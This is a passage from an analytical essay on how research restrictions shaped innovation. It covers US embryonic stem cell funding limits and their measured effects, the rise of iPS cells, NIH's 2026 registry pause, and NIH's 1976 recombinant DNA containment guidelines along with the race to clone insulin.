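A legal gap may now slow that recovery more than illegal production does. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments made this exception because they assumed only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. The paper projects that 3.6 percent will escape between 2024 and 2100. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over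 the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. Some of the feedstock is used to make the substitutes, including carbon tetrachloride, which destroys ozone and is a starting material for HFO-1234yf.

Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, as a by-product. The factories are supposed to capture and destroy it, but there is more of it in the air than countries' reports can account for. The parties to the protocol discussed the discrepancy in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed to encourage countries to share their atmospheric data voluntarily. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host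 countries.

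## US limits on funding embryonic stem cell research

US limits on embryonic stem cell research applied only to federal funding, so they were much narrower than the Montreal Protocol, which limited how much of a chemical anyone could make. In most states, scientists who found money elsewhere were free to do any research the government refused to fund.

Stem cells can copy themselves and produce specialised cells. Each kind of adult stem cell produces only a limited range of cells. Those in bone marrow, for example, make blood. Embryonic stem cells are pluripotent, meaning they can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types. To obtain them, researchers take an embryo about five days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment, and remove the inner cluster of cells that would have formed the fetus. This destroys the embryo. The cells can divide indefinitely in a dish, and scientists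 call all the cells descended from one embryo a line. Laboratories can share a line for decades without using another embryo.

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Doctors hoped to use them to grow replacements for cells that disease destroys, such as the insulin-producing cells lost in type 1 diabetes. People who believed that an embryo has the moral status of a person thought no such benefit could justify destroying one to obtain the cells.

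### What federal money could pay for

Thomson could not use federal money for this work. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress first attached to its spending bill for 1996 and has renewed every year since, forbids federal funding of research that creates or destroys human embryos. He used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, instead.

The amendment didn't settle whether the government could fund research on a stem cell line that someone else had already derived from an embryo. In 1999 Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services, concluded that it could, because a stem cell is not an embryo. Opponents saw this as a workaround, because it gave scientists a reason to want more embryos destroyed. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published guidelines based on Rabb's opinion and invited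 proposals, which it planned to review in March 2001. George W. Bush became president that January and put the funding on hold.

Bush announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. Federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines that existed by then, but not for deriving new lines or studying lines derived later. The cut-off date let scientists use cells from embryos that had already been destroyed without rewarding anyone for destroying more. The policy did not limit private or state funding.

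The new policy was an expansion compared with the 1990s, when research on human embryonic stem cells received no federal money. NIH spent about $24 million on such research in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. But the policy was more restrictive than the guidelines of August 2000, which had no cut-off date. Many scientists had been expecting something like those guidelines, so they saw the new policy as a loss.

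The approved lines were also less useful than they had sounded. Bush said more than 60 existed, but researchers could eventually order only about 21. Most had been grown on mouse cells, and the contamination made them a poor basis for treating patients. A scientist with federal money who also wanted to study newer lines had to set up a physically and organisationally separate laboratory.

### How far American research fell behind

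*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates the policy's effect on American research. It starts with 16 papers that an NIH report of June 2001 had identified as seminal work on human embryonic stem cells. Researchers in the field could hardly avoid citing at least one of them, so counting the papers that cited them, by year and by country, gives a rough measure of how much each country was building on the discovery.

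The comparison field was RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off individual genes. Like human embryonic stem cells, RNAi was an American breakthrough of 1998 that biologists considered very important, and few laboratories could switch between the two. Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences, but with proportions in place of plain counts. In simplified form, their measure is

effect = (US_E ÷ F_E) ÷ (US_R ÷ F_R)

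US_E is American output on embryonic stem cells divided by its pre-policy level, F_E is the same ratio for foreign output, and US_R and F_R are the equivalents for RNAi. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each published 100 papers a year in each field before the policy. A few years later, each group publishes 300 a year on RNAi, but on embryonic stem cells the foreign laboratories publish 200 and the American ones 120. The effect is (1.2 ÷ 2) ÷ (3 ÷ 3) = 0.6, a shortfall of 40 percent, even though American output on embryonic stem cells has grown by a fifth.

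American output averaged 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The gap was about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year of the data, Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American output statistically from the expected level.

The shortfall was already 51 percent in 2001, too early for the August policy to explain. A paper takes six months to a year to appear, so most papers published in 2001 came from work that scientists had finished before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues suggest the cause was uncertainty, after the disputed 2000 election, about whether the new president would forbid federal funding altogether. If they are right, part of the early loss came from scientists waiting to learn what the rule would be.

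The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues found a smaller effect, with a clear shortfall only in 2002 and 2003, when they used research on animal and adult stem cells, which looks like a closer match than RNAi. This is surprising, because laboratories that lost funding for human embryonic cells could easily have switched to these other cells, which would have enlarged the comparison field and exaggerated the effect. Perhaps the dispute over embryos also held back other work in the same laboratories, many of which used several kinds of stem cell. Or perhaps Americans did unusually well in RNAi, which would make any field look weak beside it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a comparison with unrelated papers from the same journals gave much the same result as the one with RNAi.

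Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They collected 79,939 articles on stem cells, including 1,847 on human embryonic stem cells, and 13,813 articles on RNAi. They recorded the country where each author worked, and classified countries other than the US by their rules on embryonic stem cells as either flexible (Britain, Israel, China and 31 others) or constrained (Germany, Italy, Japan and seven others).

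| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

These shares cover 1999 to 2010 for stem cells and 1998 to 2010 for RNAi. The US share of embryonic stem cell papers was at least as large as its share of papers in the other fields, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total.

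The table also supports a less favorable reading for the US. The constrained countries largely dropped out of embryonic stem cell research, and the flexible countries took nearly all of the share they left. Of the papers from the US and the flexible countries, Americans wrote 48 percent of those on RNAi, 39 percent of those on embryonic stem cells, and 40 percent of those on other stem cells. By this measure, the US lost ground in embryonic stem cell research compared with RNAi but hardly any compared with other stem cell research, which is roughly the pattern that Furman and colleagues found.

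Timing accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Only 42 of the 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers in Vakili and colleagues' collection appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the policy could have halved American output in those years without visibly changing the total for the decade. A delay of a few years in a new field is easy to miss in a count of papers, but it may still matter to patients.

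Neither study measures exactly how much research the US lost, because foreign laboratories may have gained from its policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people involved in regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance in the field. Furman and colleagues' ratio double-counts any work that moved abroad, and would do the same for researchers who moved into the comparison field, so it overstates the American loss.

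### Private money, state money and foreign colleagues

American scientists responded to the policy mostly by shifting their research to other sources of money or to partners in countries with looser rules, and few had to move themselves.

Both routes were easier for people at famous universities. Furman and colleagues found an average shortfall of about 33 percent at the 25 top-ranked American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities had recovered almost completely by 2004, while the rest did not fully catch up during the study period.

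Harvard was rich enough to continue the research with private money. Douglas Melton's group there used private money to derive 17 new embryonic lines, which it published in March 2004. The university founded the Harvard Stem Cell Institute the same year, and by 2006 donors had given the institute about $50 million. Several professors kept separate laboratories for their work on embryonic cells. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field was about as large as public funding in the years after 2001, though nobody kept a proper count. Universities with few wealthy donors could not raise money this way, so the policy concentrated research at universities that already had money.

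International collaboration held up better than purely American work. Papers with both American and foreign authors declined in 2001 but showed no shortfall afterwards. The choice of partners also fits the idea that scientists sought looser rules. In Vakili and colleagues' data, Americans working on embryonic stem cells from 2002 to 2010 partnered with authors in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with authors in constrained ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5.

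Several states also offered money, most of all California. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion through bonds for stem cell research over ten years. It also created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to spend the money, with priority for research that the federal government would not fund. The programme's average of $300 million a year was more than three times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008. Opponents sued, which prevented California from selling the bonds until 2007, so the agency had to fund its first grants with other loans.

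State money came too late to start the recovery. American output began to improve in 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Vakili and colleagues found that publications followed similar trends in states with and without funding until about 2007, then rose steeply in states that had started funding early and fell in states that never did. California and Massachusetts came to account for 42 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells. Both were already strong in biology, which is partly why they voted for the money, but the sharp divergence between states after the grants began suggests that the grants made a difference.

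The policy most clearly affected the derivation of new lines, the activity it targeted. Vakili and colleagues report a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that American derivation research fell by about 6 percent relative to other American work on embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible rules did relatively more of it, especially from 2002 to 2005. For anyone who wanted fewer embryos destroyed, this was a poor result, because an embryo destroyed in Singapore counts as much as one destroyed in Boston. The policy did achieve the narrower aim of keeping American taxpayers from paying for or encouraging the destruction of embryos.

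Proposition 71 also created a state agency that outlasted the 2001 federal policy it was meant to offset. President Obama ended that policy in March 2009 and let NIH fund research on newer lines, though Dickey-Wicker still barred NIH from paying to derive them. In 2020, California voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion.

### Whether the limits produced iPS cells

Embryonic stem cell research still destroyed embryos when it moved elsewhere. Its opponents hoped for a substitute, and in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University announced one. They had turned ordinary mouse skin cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which behaved almost exactly like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each reported the same result with human cells.

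A skin cell contains the same genes as an embryonic stem cell but uses different ones. The Kyoto team chose 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and used viruses to insert all of them into mouse skin cells. A few of the cells became pluripotent. The team then left out one gene at a time to find which were needed, and narrowed the set to four. Making iPS cells does not require an embryo. They can also be made from the patient's own cells, which should make immune rejection less likely.

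The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had sat on President Bush's bioethics council, argued in the *Washington Post* on 30 November 2007 that the discovery vindicated Bush. In his view, the president had held to a moral limit until scientists found a way to respect it. Krauthammer himself would have set a looser limit, allowing research on leftover embryos from fertility clinics and prohibiting only the creation of embryos for research.

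The American dispute made people think about alternatives. In 2005 the bioethics council published a report on ways to obtain pluripotent cells without destroying an embryo, including turning adult cells back into stem cells. William Hurlbut, a member of the council, proposed another method, called altered nuclear transfer. A scientist would switch off a gene in the nucleus of a body cell and put that nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. The result would yield stem cells but could never develop into a baby. Hurlbut considered the method a substitute because he believed it did not create an embryo, while critics saw it as a workaround that created an embryo with a fatal defect. The method became unnecessary once iPS cells existed.

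But iPS cells came from Japan, so the case for Krauthammer's view depends largely on why Yamanaka looked for them. He told the *New York Times* in December 2007 that he had seen an embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic about eight years earlier. He said he realised that "there was such a small difference between it and my daughters", and thought there must be another way to do the research.

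Japan also restricted embryonic stem cell research. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) recalled that researchers in Japan were not allowed to use human embryonic stem cells when Thomson isolated them in 1998. Japan later permitted the work under strict review, but its scientists seem to have remained at a disadvantage. In Vakili and colleagues' figures, they contributed 9 or 10 percent of the papers in the comparison fields but only 4 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. If any government's restriction influenced Yamanaka, it was more likely Japan's than America's.

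The Bush policy can't have prompted Yamanaka's project. He set his laboratory the goal of making pluripotent cells from adult ones when he moved to the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 1999, more than a year before Bush took office. The Dickey-Wicker amendment was already in force by then, so American objections to embryo research could still have influenced him. But the amendment restricted only US federal spending, which wasn't funding his research.

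Yamanaka also had reasons unrelated to any rule. Most laboratories in the field, including famous ones, were trying to turn embryonic stem cells into other types, such as heart and nerve cells. His was small and new, and he thought it unwise to compete with them, so he tried to reverse the process. In an interview in the Japan Patent Office's *Messages from Modern Inventors to the Next Generation*, he also said he had entered the competition late and had little chance of winning. He also hoped to solve the problem of immune rejection, which would have existed even if nobody had objected to the use of embryos.

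Thomson and Alan Leshner, who headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science, answered Krauthammer's argument in the *Washington Post* a few days later. They wrote that scientists had made the advance despite the restrictions, and that both teams had relied on earlier research with embryonic stem cells. Thomson wanted more funding for that research, which gave him a reason to play down any benefit from the limits. But he had also led one of the two teams, so he was in a good position to know what its work had depended on.

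The way Yamanaka found the four genes supports them. He came to the subject through mouse embryonic stem cells, which no rule on human embryos covered. While studying a gene he thought might prevent cancer, he found that mouse cells without it could still multiply but had trouble becoming specialised. This led him to ask what keeps a cell pluripotent. He later chose his candidate genes because they were active in embryonic stem cells or important to them. For the human version, scientists also needed to know how to keep human pluripotent cells alive and recognise them, which they had learned from embryonic lines. Popp similarly found that incentives for energy-saving inventions achieve little unless there is earlier research to build on. A complete ban on embryonic stem cell research might well have delayed the substitute.

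The idea of returning an adult cell to an embryonic state was also much older than the dispute. David Scadden, a co-founder of the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, traced the advance to the British biologist John Gurdon. In 1962 Gurdon moved the nucleus of a specialised frog cell into an egg without a nucleus and obtained tadpoles, which showed that the specialised cell still had all the genes needed to make a whole animal. Scientists extended this result to mammals in 1996 with the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Researchers had also found single genes that could change one type of cell into another. Yamanaka described the idea that some combination of genes could make a cell pluripotent as a simple logical step from these discoveries. He didn't know how many genes it would take, and thought the project might last 30 years or longer.

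The 2001 policy is therefore unlikely to have caused the invention of iPS cells. A weaker version of Krauthammer's claim is more plausible, that widespread moral objections to using embryos, which also lay behind the rules in Japan and the US, made an alternative more attractive to Yamanaka. His story about the fertility clinic supports this by showing that he shared the objections, but he could have held them without any law.

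The American limits may have had more influence on how quickly laboratories adopted iPS cells once they existed. From November 2007 until the policy ended in 2009, an American scientist with a federal grant could use that money to make new iPS lines but not to study new embryonic ones. In June 2007, after mouse iPS cells had been reported but before human ones, Bush also ordered NIH to support research on ways of obtaining pluripotent cells without harming embryos. It is hard to separate the effect of these incentives from the appeal of cells that are cheap and easy to make, because laboratories in countries with flexible rules adopted iPS cells too.

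### Complements and replacements

Krauthammer declared the debate over embryonic stem cells finished. If iPS cells could do everything that embryonic ones could, laboratories should have begun to replace embryonic cells with iPS cells. Scott, McCormick and co-authors tested this in *Democracy Derived?* (2011) by examining which kinds of cell appeared in published research. They found that research on iPS cells was growing fast, but many of the papers also used embryonic lines, and this joint use was increasing. They concluded that the two kinds of cell were complements.

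The main reason was that scientists needed a standard. Researchers who make a new iPS line have to show that it is pluripotent, and the obvious way is to compare it with an embryonic line that other laboratories know well. The comparison matters because reprogramming can leave defects. One of Yamanaka's original four genes, c-Myc, can cause cancer, and in 2007 his group reported that about a fifth of the mice descended from its iPS cells had developed tumours. Later methods avoided inserting c-Myc permanently, but researchers still had to check the resulting cells.

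Scott and co-authors warned that cutting off funds for embryonic stem cells would also damage research on iPS cells, because the two are complements and restricting one makes the other less useful. Supporters of a restriction usually hope it will instead push people toward a substitute. However, the evidence covers only the first few years after iPS cells were discovered, when every laboratory needed a standard to check its results against. iPS cells could still replace embryonic stem cells later, since a technology can need its predecessor as a standard only at first.

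### NIH's pause in 2026

In January 2026, NIH cited the progress of alternatives as a reason to reconsider the use of embryonic stem cells, much as governments tightened the ozone treaty once substitutes existed. On 23 January it stopped reviewing new lines for its registry, which lists the embryonic lines that scientists may study with federal money. It also asked the public where other kinds of cell could replace embryonic ones and which research would be impossible without embryonic cells. Scientists may still use federal money to study the 503 lines already on the list.

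NIH (2026) said that researchers had been submitting fewer lines for approval and that it had approved the last one in December 2023. Its spending on human embryonic stem cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on human iPS cells was rising steadily. These figures show that iPS cells have become more important, but not that embryonic ones are dispensable. Most laboratories may already have the lines they need, since they can choose from 503, more than 200 of which have mutations associated with diseases. The spending figures also partly reflect NIH's own funding decisions.

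The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected on 24 April and called for NIH to lift the pause. It argued, much as Scott and co-authors had 15 years earlier, that iPS cells do not replace embryonic stem cells, because scientists still rely on embryonic ones as the benchmark. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, the society also said that further restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money cannot pay for deriving lines anyway. That claim is too strong, because access to federal grants makes a new line more valuable to other laboratories, so closing the registry could discourage someone with private money from deriving one. Bush's cut-off date relied on the same reasoning.

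Opponents of embryo research want NIH to go further. In *Public Comment*, Louttit (2026) asked NIH on behalf of the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute to stop funding research on embryonic stem cells altogether. Members of Congress have made the same request in a letter to President Trump, and ISSCR has also replied to that letter.

The two sides disagree about what the treatment record shows. EPPC (2026), a conservative policy institute in Washington, told NIH that after 28 years no country had fully approved a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. A treatment made from the substitute, iPS cells, seems to have been approved first, since Gladstone Institutes' *The 2026 Ogawa-Yamanaka Stem Cell Prize Awarded to Jun Takahashi* describes an iPS-based therapy for Parkinson's disease as clinically approved. But embryonic stem cell treatments for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes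 have reached late-stage trials, and the ISSCR fears that new restrictions could derail them. The lack of approved treatments is also weak evidence about the cells themselves, because American researchers had limited access to federal money and good cell lines for much of those 28 years.

NIH closed its request for comments on 24 April and does not appear to have announced a decision on the pause since then. Other federal restrictions have concerned fetal tissue, which is distinct from embryonic stem cells. In January, the day before it announced the pause on embryonic lines, NIH stopped funding research on tissue from elective abortions. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, did the same on 20 October, as Ertelt (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* for the anti-abortion site LifeNews. The department's order took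 effect immediately and expires in October 2028.

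## Safety conditions on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA prohibited a few kinds of experiment and allowed the rest under safety conditions. Some proposals for AI would similarly let companies release a model once it passes safety tests. The 2001 stem cell policy was less flexible, because a scientist could do nothing to make a newer cell line eligible for federal money.

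Recombinant DNA is DNA from two sources that scientists have joined in a test tube. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their chromosome. A biologist can cut plasmids open with an enzyme and mix them with fragments of DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and some of the plasmids will take in a piece of frog DNA. A plasmid that carries foreign DNA is called a vector. Bacteria take up the vector and copy it each time they divide, so one cell soon becomes billions with the same frog gene. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* puts the foreign share of their DNA at less than one part in a thousand. But if the cells can read a foreign gene, they make the protein it codes for, which could be a human hormone.

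### From the moratorium to the guidelines

The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, into the bacterium. When she described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread from person to person in gut bacteria. He urged Berg to stop the project, and Mertz gave it up (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

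By the end of 1973, other scientists had put frog DNA into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, or join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids. They asked only for caution with DNA from animals themselves. The moratorium was voluntary and narrower than later accounts sometimes imply.

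In February 1975 about 150 people, including 52 foreign scientists and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if scientists matched the containment to the estimated risk. They discussed only technical risks, as the biologist David Baltimore had opened the meeting by setting aside military uses and the genetic engineering of humans.

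NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then adopted it for their own grants. The guidelines were not law, and the penalty for ignoring them was losing federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of the House or Senate, so no national law ever made private companies comply.

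### Physical and biological containment

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory followed ordinary good practice, like a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 kept the whole room at low pressure so that air flowed inward. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The United States had very few P4 laboratories.

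Biological containment depended on the microbe, and all three levels used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that doesn't usually settle in a healthy gut. EK1 used ordinary K-12 with approved types of vector. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the vector until no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

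Singer thought a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escape from an EK2 experiment, the chance that even one survives with its foreign DNA is at most about 1 in 100,000. But a dense 100-millilitre culture holds roughly 100 billion cells, and up to 1,000 of those could survive, so using a weakened microbe did not make it safe to pour the culture down the sink. The guidelines always combined biological containment, such as weakened microbes, with physical containment.

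| Source of the inserted DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, rats and other non-primate mammals | P3 and EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

These levels apply to "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist inserts a mixture of fragments without knowing what most of them do. A scientist who first purified the wanted gene to 99 percent and showed that it was harmless could drop one level of either kind.

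The last row of the table shows that with a better microbe, an EK3 system, work with human DNA would no longer have required a P4 laboratory. In the terms of induced innovation, the guidelines made secure laboratories a scarce input and rewarded anyone who found a way to rely on them less. The reward wasn't enough to produce an EK3 system quickly, and nobody had submitted one by January 1977.

### Chi-1776

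An EK2 system came sooner. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed at Asilomar a form of *E. coli* that would die if it escaped, and volunteered to build it. He produced a strain called chi-1776.

*E. coli* builds its cell wall partly from diaminopimelic acid (DAP), which is scarce outside laboratories. A strain that cannot make its own DAP should fall apart if it grows without a supply. In *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, his patent on chi-1776 and related strains, Curtiss reports that his first attempt grew in broth without DAP and survived passage through a rat's intestines. He suspected that the mutation blocking DAP production was reversing, so he added a deletion, which cannot reverse. The new strain could still survive without DAP under some conditions because it made colanic acid, a slime that holds a cell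 together when its wall is defective, so Curtiss had to eliminate the slime as well.

The finished strain also needs an outside supply of thymine or a related compound to make DNA, and without that supply its DNA breaks down. It can't survive in the gut because it is sensitive to bile, and it is also sensitive to the detergents in waste water. Where he could, Curtiss gave the bacteria two separate faults in the same function. If one cell in a million undid a given fault by chance, only about one in a trillion would undo both.

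Curtiss applied for the patent on 27 September 1976, 19 months after Asilomar, and by January 1977 NIH had certified chi-1776 for use with two plasmids. This was fast for a safety technology that nobody had tried to build before 1975, but it was still a long wait for biologists who wanted to use it.

The weaknesses that kept chi-1776 from surviving in a sewer also made it hard to work with in the laboratory. Researchers had to add DAP to every growth medium, and even to the liquid they used to dilute samples. The cell walls were so fragile that a trace of detergent left on a flask could harm the cells. *Safety by design*, a 2023 review of biosafety methods, notes that laboratories eventually dropped chi-1776 for strains that were easier to use. Many of today's strains still have similar but milder nutritional weaknesses. Researchers who design containment systems still cite NIH's limit of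 one in 100 million as the benchmark.

### The race to clone human insulin

People with diabetes in the 1970s injected insulin from cattle and pigs. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, follows three teams that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Two of them, at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), planned to take messenger RNA, the cell's working copy of a gene, from pancreas tissue and use an enzyme to copy it into DNA. The guidelines treated this copied DNA like DNA taken directly from the animal. Both teams practised on rat tissue, which required P3 and EK2, and would need P4 when they moved on to human tissue.

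In January 1977, Axel Ullrich started cloning the rat insulin gene at UCSF, using pBR322, a new plasmid from Herbert Boyer's laboratory there. NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it, and the guidelines required both. Ullrich's team noticed the problem on 4 February. Stern writes that the work then stopped, but Yi writes that it continued until 3 March, long enough to show that one clone contained insulin sequences, and that the team destroyed the clones afterwards. Both agree that the team repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid, pMB9, and published that version. Some scientists doubted that the team had repeated it, because they finished only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9.

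The team told NIH about the breach informally but left it out of both the paper and the press conference. It became public only when *Science* reported it later in 1977. Ullrich may have honestly confused "approved" with "certified", but the laboratory's attitude to the rules probably made such a mistake more likely. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory at about this time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The physical danger was probably slight, since Boyer's laboratory used the same plasmid for another project that year, but the breach weakened the claim that scientists could be trusted to police themselves.

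In 1976 the Cambridge city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at MIT and Harvard, where Walter Gilbert's group was based. A review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony, then recommended letting the research continue, largely under NIH's rules. By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria producing rat insulin. To work on the human gene, Gilbert and three colleagues got a month in a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. Biogen, a new biotechnology company, paid for the trip. The researchers had contaminated their samples while preparing to travel, but they discovered this only after much of the work was done and had no time to start again.

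Yi says the group could clone only rat genes at Porton Down. Stern, who interviewed Gilbert, says the aim was human insulin. Stern's account makes more sense, because cloning a rat gene would not have required a laboratory like Porton Down.

Ullrich also went abroad that summer, to a site in France that belonged to the drug company Eli Lilly, and he too lost his samples to contamination on the way. The rules there were somewhat looser, so his trip resembles the stem cell scientists' later search for permissive countries. Gilbert's trip bears little or no resemblance to that search, because he went to Britain for a suitable laboratory, which he lacked at home. Singer had found the British guidelines similar to the American ones overall, though less strict at the highest level.

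### Genentech's synthetic gene

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in April 1976. Their partners at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, avoided human tissue. The chemist Keiichi Itakura assembled genes from off-the-shelf chemicals, using the protein's known structure. He, the biologist Arthur Riggs and Boyer's laboratory started with somatostatin, a smaller hormone. Bacteria were making it by August 1977.

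Insulin was harder because it has two chains. The team built a gene for each and attached it to the gene for a large bacterial protein. After the bacteria made the combined proteins, the scientists cut the insulin chains free, purified them and joined them together. They succeeded on 24 August 1978. Gilbert, a competitor, told The Harvard Crimson (1978) that the method was inefficient and suited only small genes. Long genes were indeed much harder to build one piece at a time. Lilly had the insulin on the market by 1983.

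Stern's statement that the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA may be too simple. Singer's summary mentions no exemption, and a synthetic gene in a plasmid fits its general definition of recombinant DNA. But the guidelines set containment mainly by the organism the DNA came from, and Itakura made his DNA from chemicals. Genentech's own laboratory also did not have to follow the guidelines at all because the company was private, whereas Harvard and UCSF had to follow them because they took federal money.

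On balance, the synthetic gene was closer to a safer substitute than to a workaround, because the main worry was that primate DNA might carry something unknown. Singer gives two reasons for the strict treatment of primate DNA: primate tissue might harbour dangerous viruses, and primate genes might have harmful effects if they worked inside people. A gene built from chemicals cannot bring a hidden virus with it, so it removed the first hazard. It did nothing about the second, because a bacterium with a synthetic insulin gene makes the same hormone as one with a natural gene.

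The guidelines clearly affected Genentech's choice. Yi reports that Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". But Riggs and Itakura had already collaborated with Boyer's laboratory on synthetic DNA. They also applied to NIH for money to make somatostatin, but NIH turned them down for lack of practical application. The rules therefore sent private money toward a method that already existed, and probably brought it into use sooner. This fits Popp's finding that earlier groundwork is needed.

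It is less certain that the rules decided the race. Yi thinks the outcome might have been different without Asilomar. Stern thinks Ullrich would have lost anyway, while Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech if the month at Porton Down had gone well. Stern gives more weight to motive. University scientists preferred natural genes because they could learn more biology from them, and they had students to train, while Genentech needed a product. Still, both of Genentech's rivals spoiled their samples on journeys they would not have made without the P4 requirement.

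### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches inside the genes of higher organisms that a cell must remove before making the protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to do anything in them. This was reassuring about shotgun experiments, but it didn't apply to the insulin projects, in which scientists were using copied or synthetic genes without introns so that the bacteria would make the protein.

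Curtiss also changed his mind. He had supported the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for NIH to ease the requirements. His opinion deserves some weight because if ordinary K-12 was safe, few people would need his strain, chi-1776.

NIH issued revised guidelines on 22 December 1978, after mailing a draft to more than 2,500 people and holding a public hearing. The new guidelines lowered most containment levels, exempted the experiments NIH considered least risky, and required local safety committees to include at least two people from outside the institution. Over the next four years, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, exempting more and more experiments.

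Berg's letter called in 1974 for an experimental programme to measure the hazards. NIH supported some experiments of this kind, but it published its first proposed plan for a risk-assessment programme only in April 1979, after the main relaxation of the rules in 1978. Like the original rules, that relaxation rested heavily on expert judgment. NIH had admitted in a draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), that it lacked the data to assess the risks precisely and that confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on the judgment of scientists.

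Many of those scientists wanted to do the experiments, which gave them an interest in finding K-12 safe. Yi argues that commercial pressure also contributed to the relaxation. Still, the later record suggests that the scientists were right. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. The absence of the expected accidents could reflect good containment rather than harmless bacteria, but much of the work took place after NIH had lowered the containment requirements.

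### Precaution or delay

The case for the conditions is that they let scientists work while the danger was uncertain. Under the guidelines, containment was to start high and come down as evidence arrived, and it did. Scientists cloned the rat insulin gene, then made somatostatin and later human insulin in bacteria, all before the guidelines were revised in December 1978. A complete ban would have prevented these experiments, and perhaps the work that persuaded people K-12 was safe.

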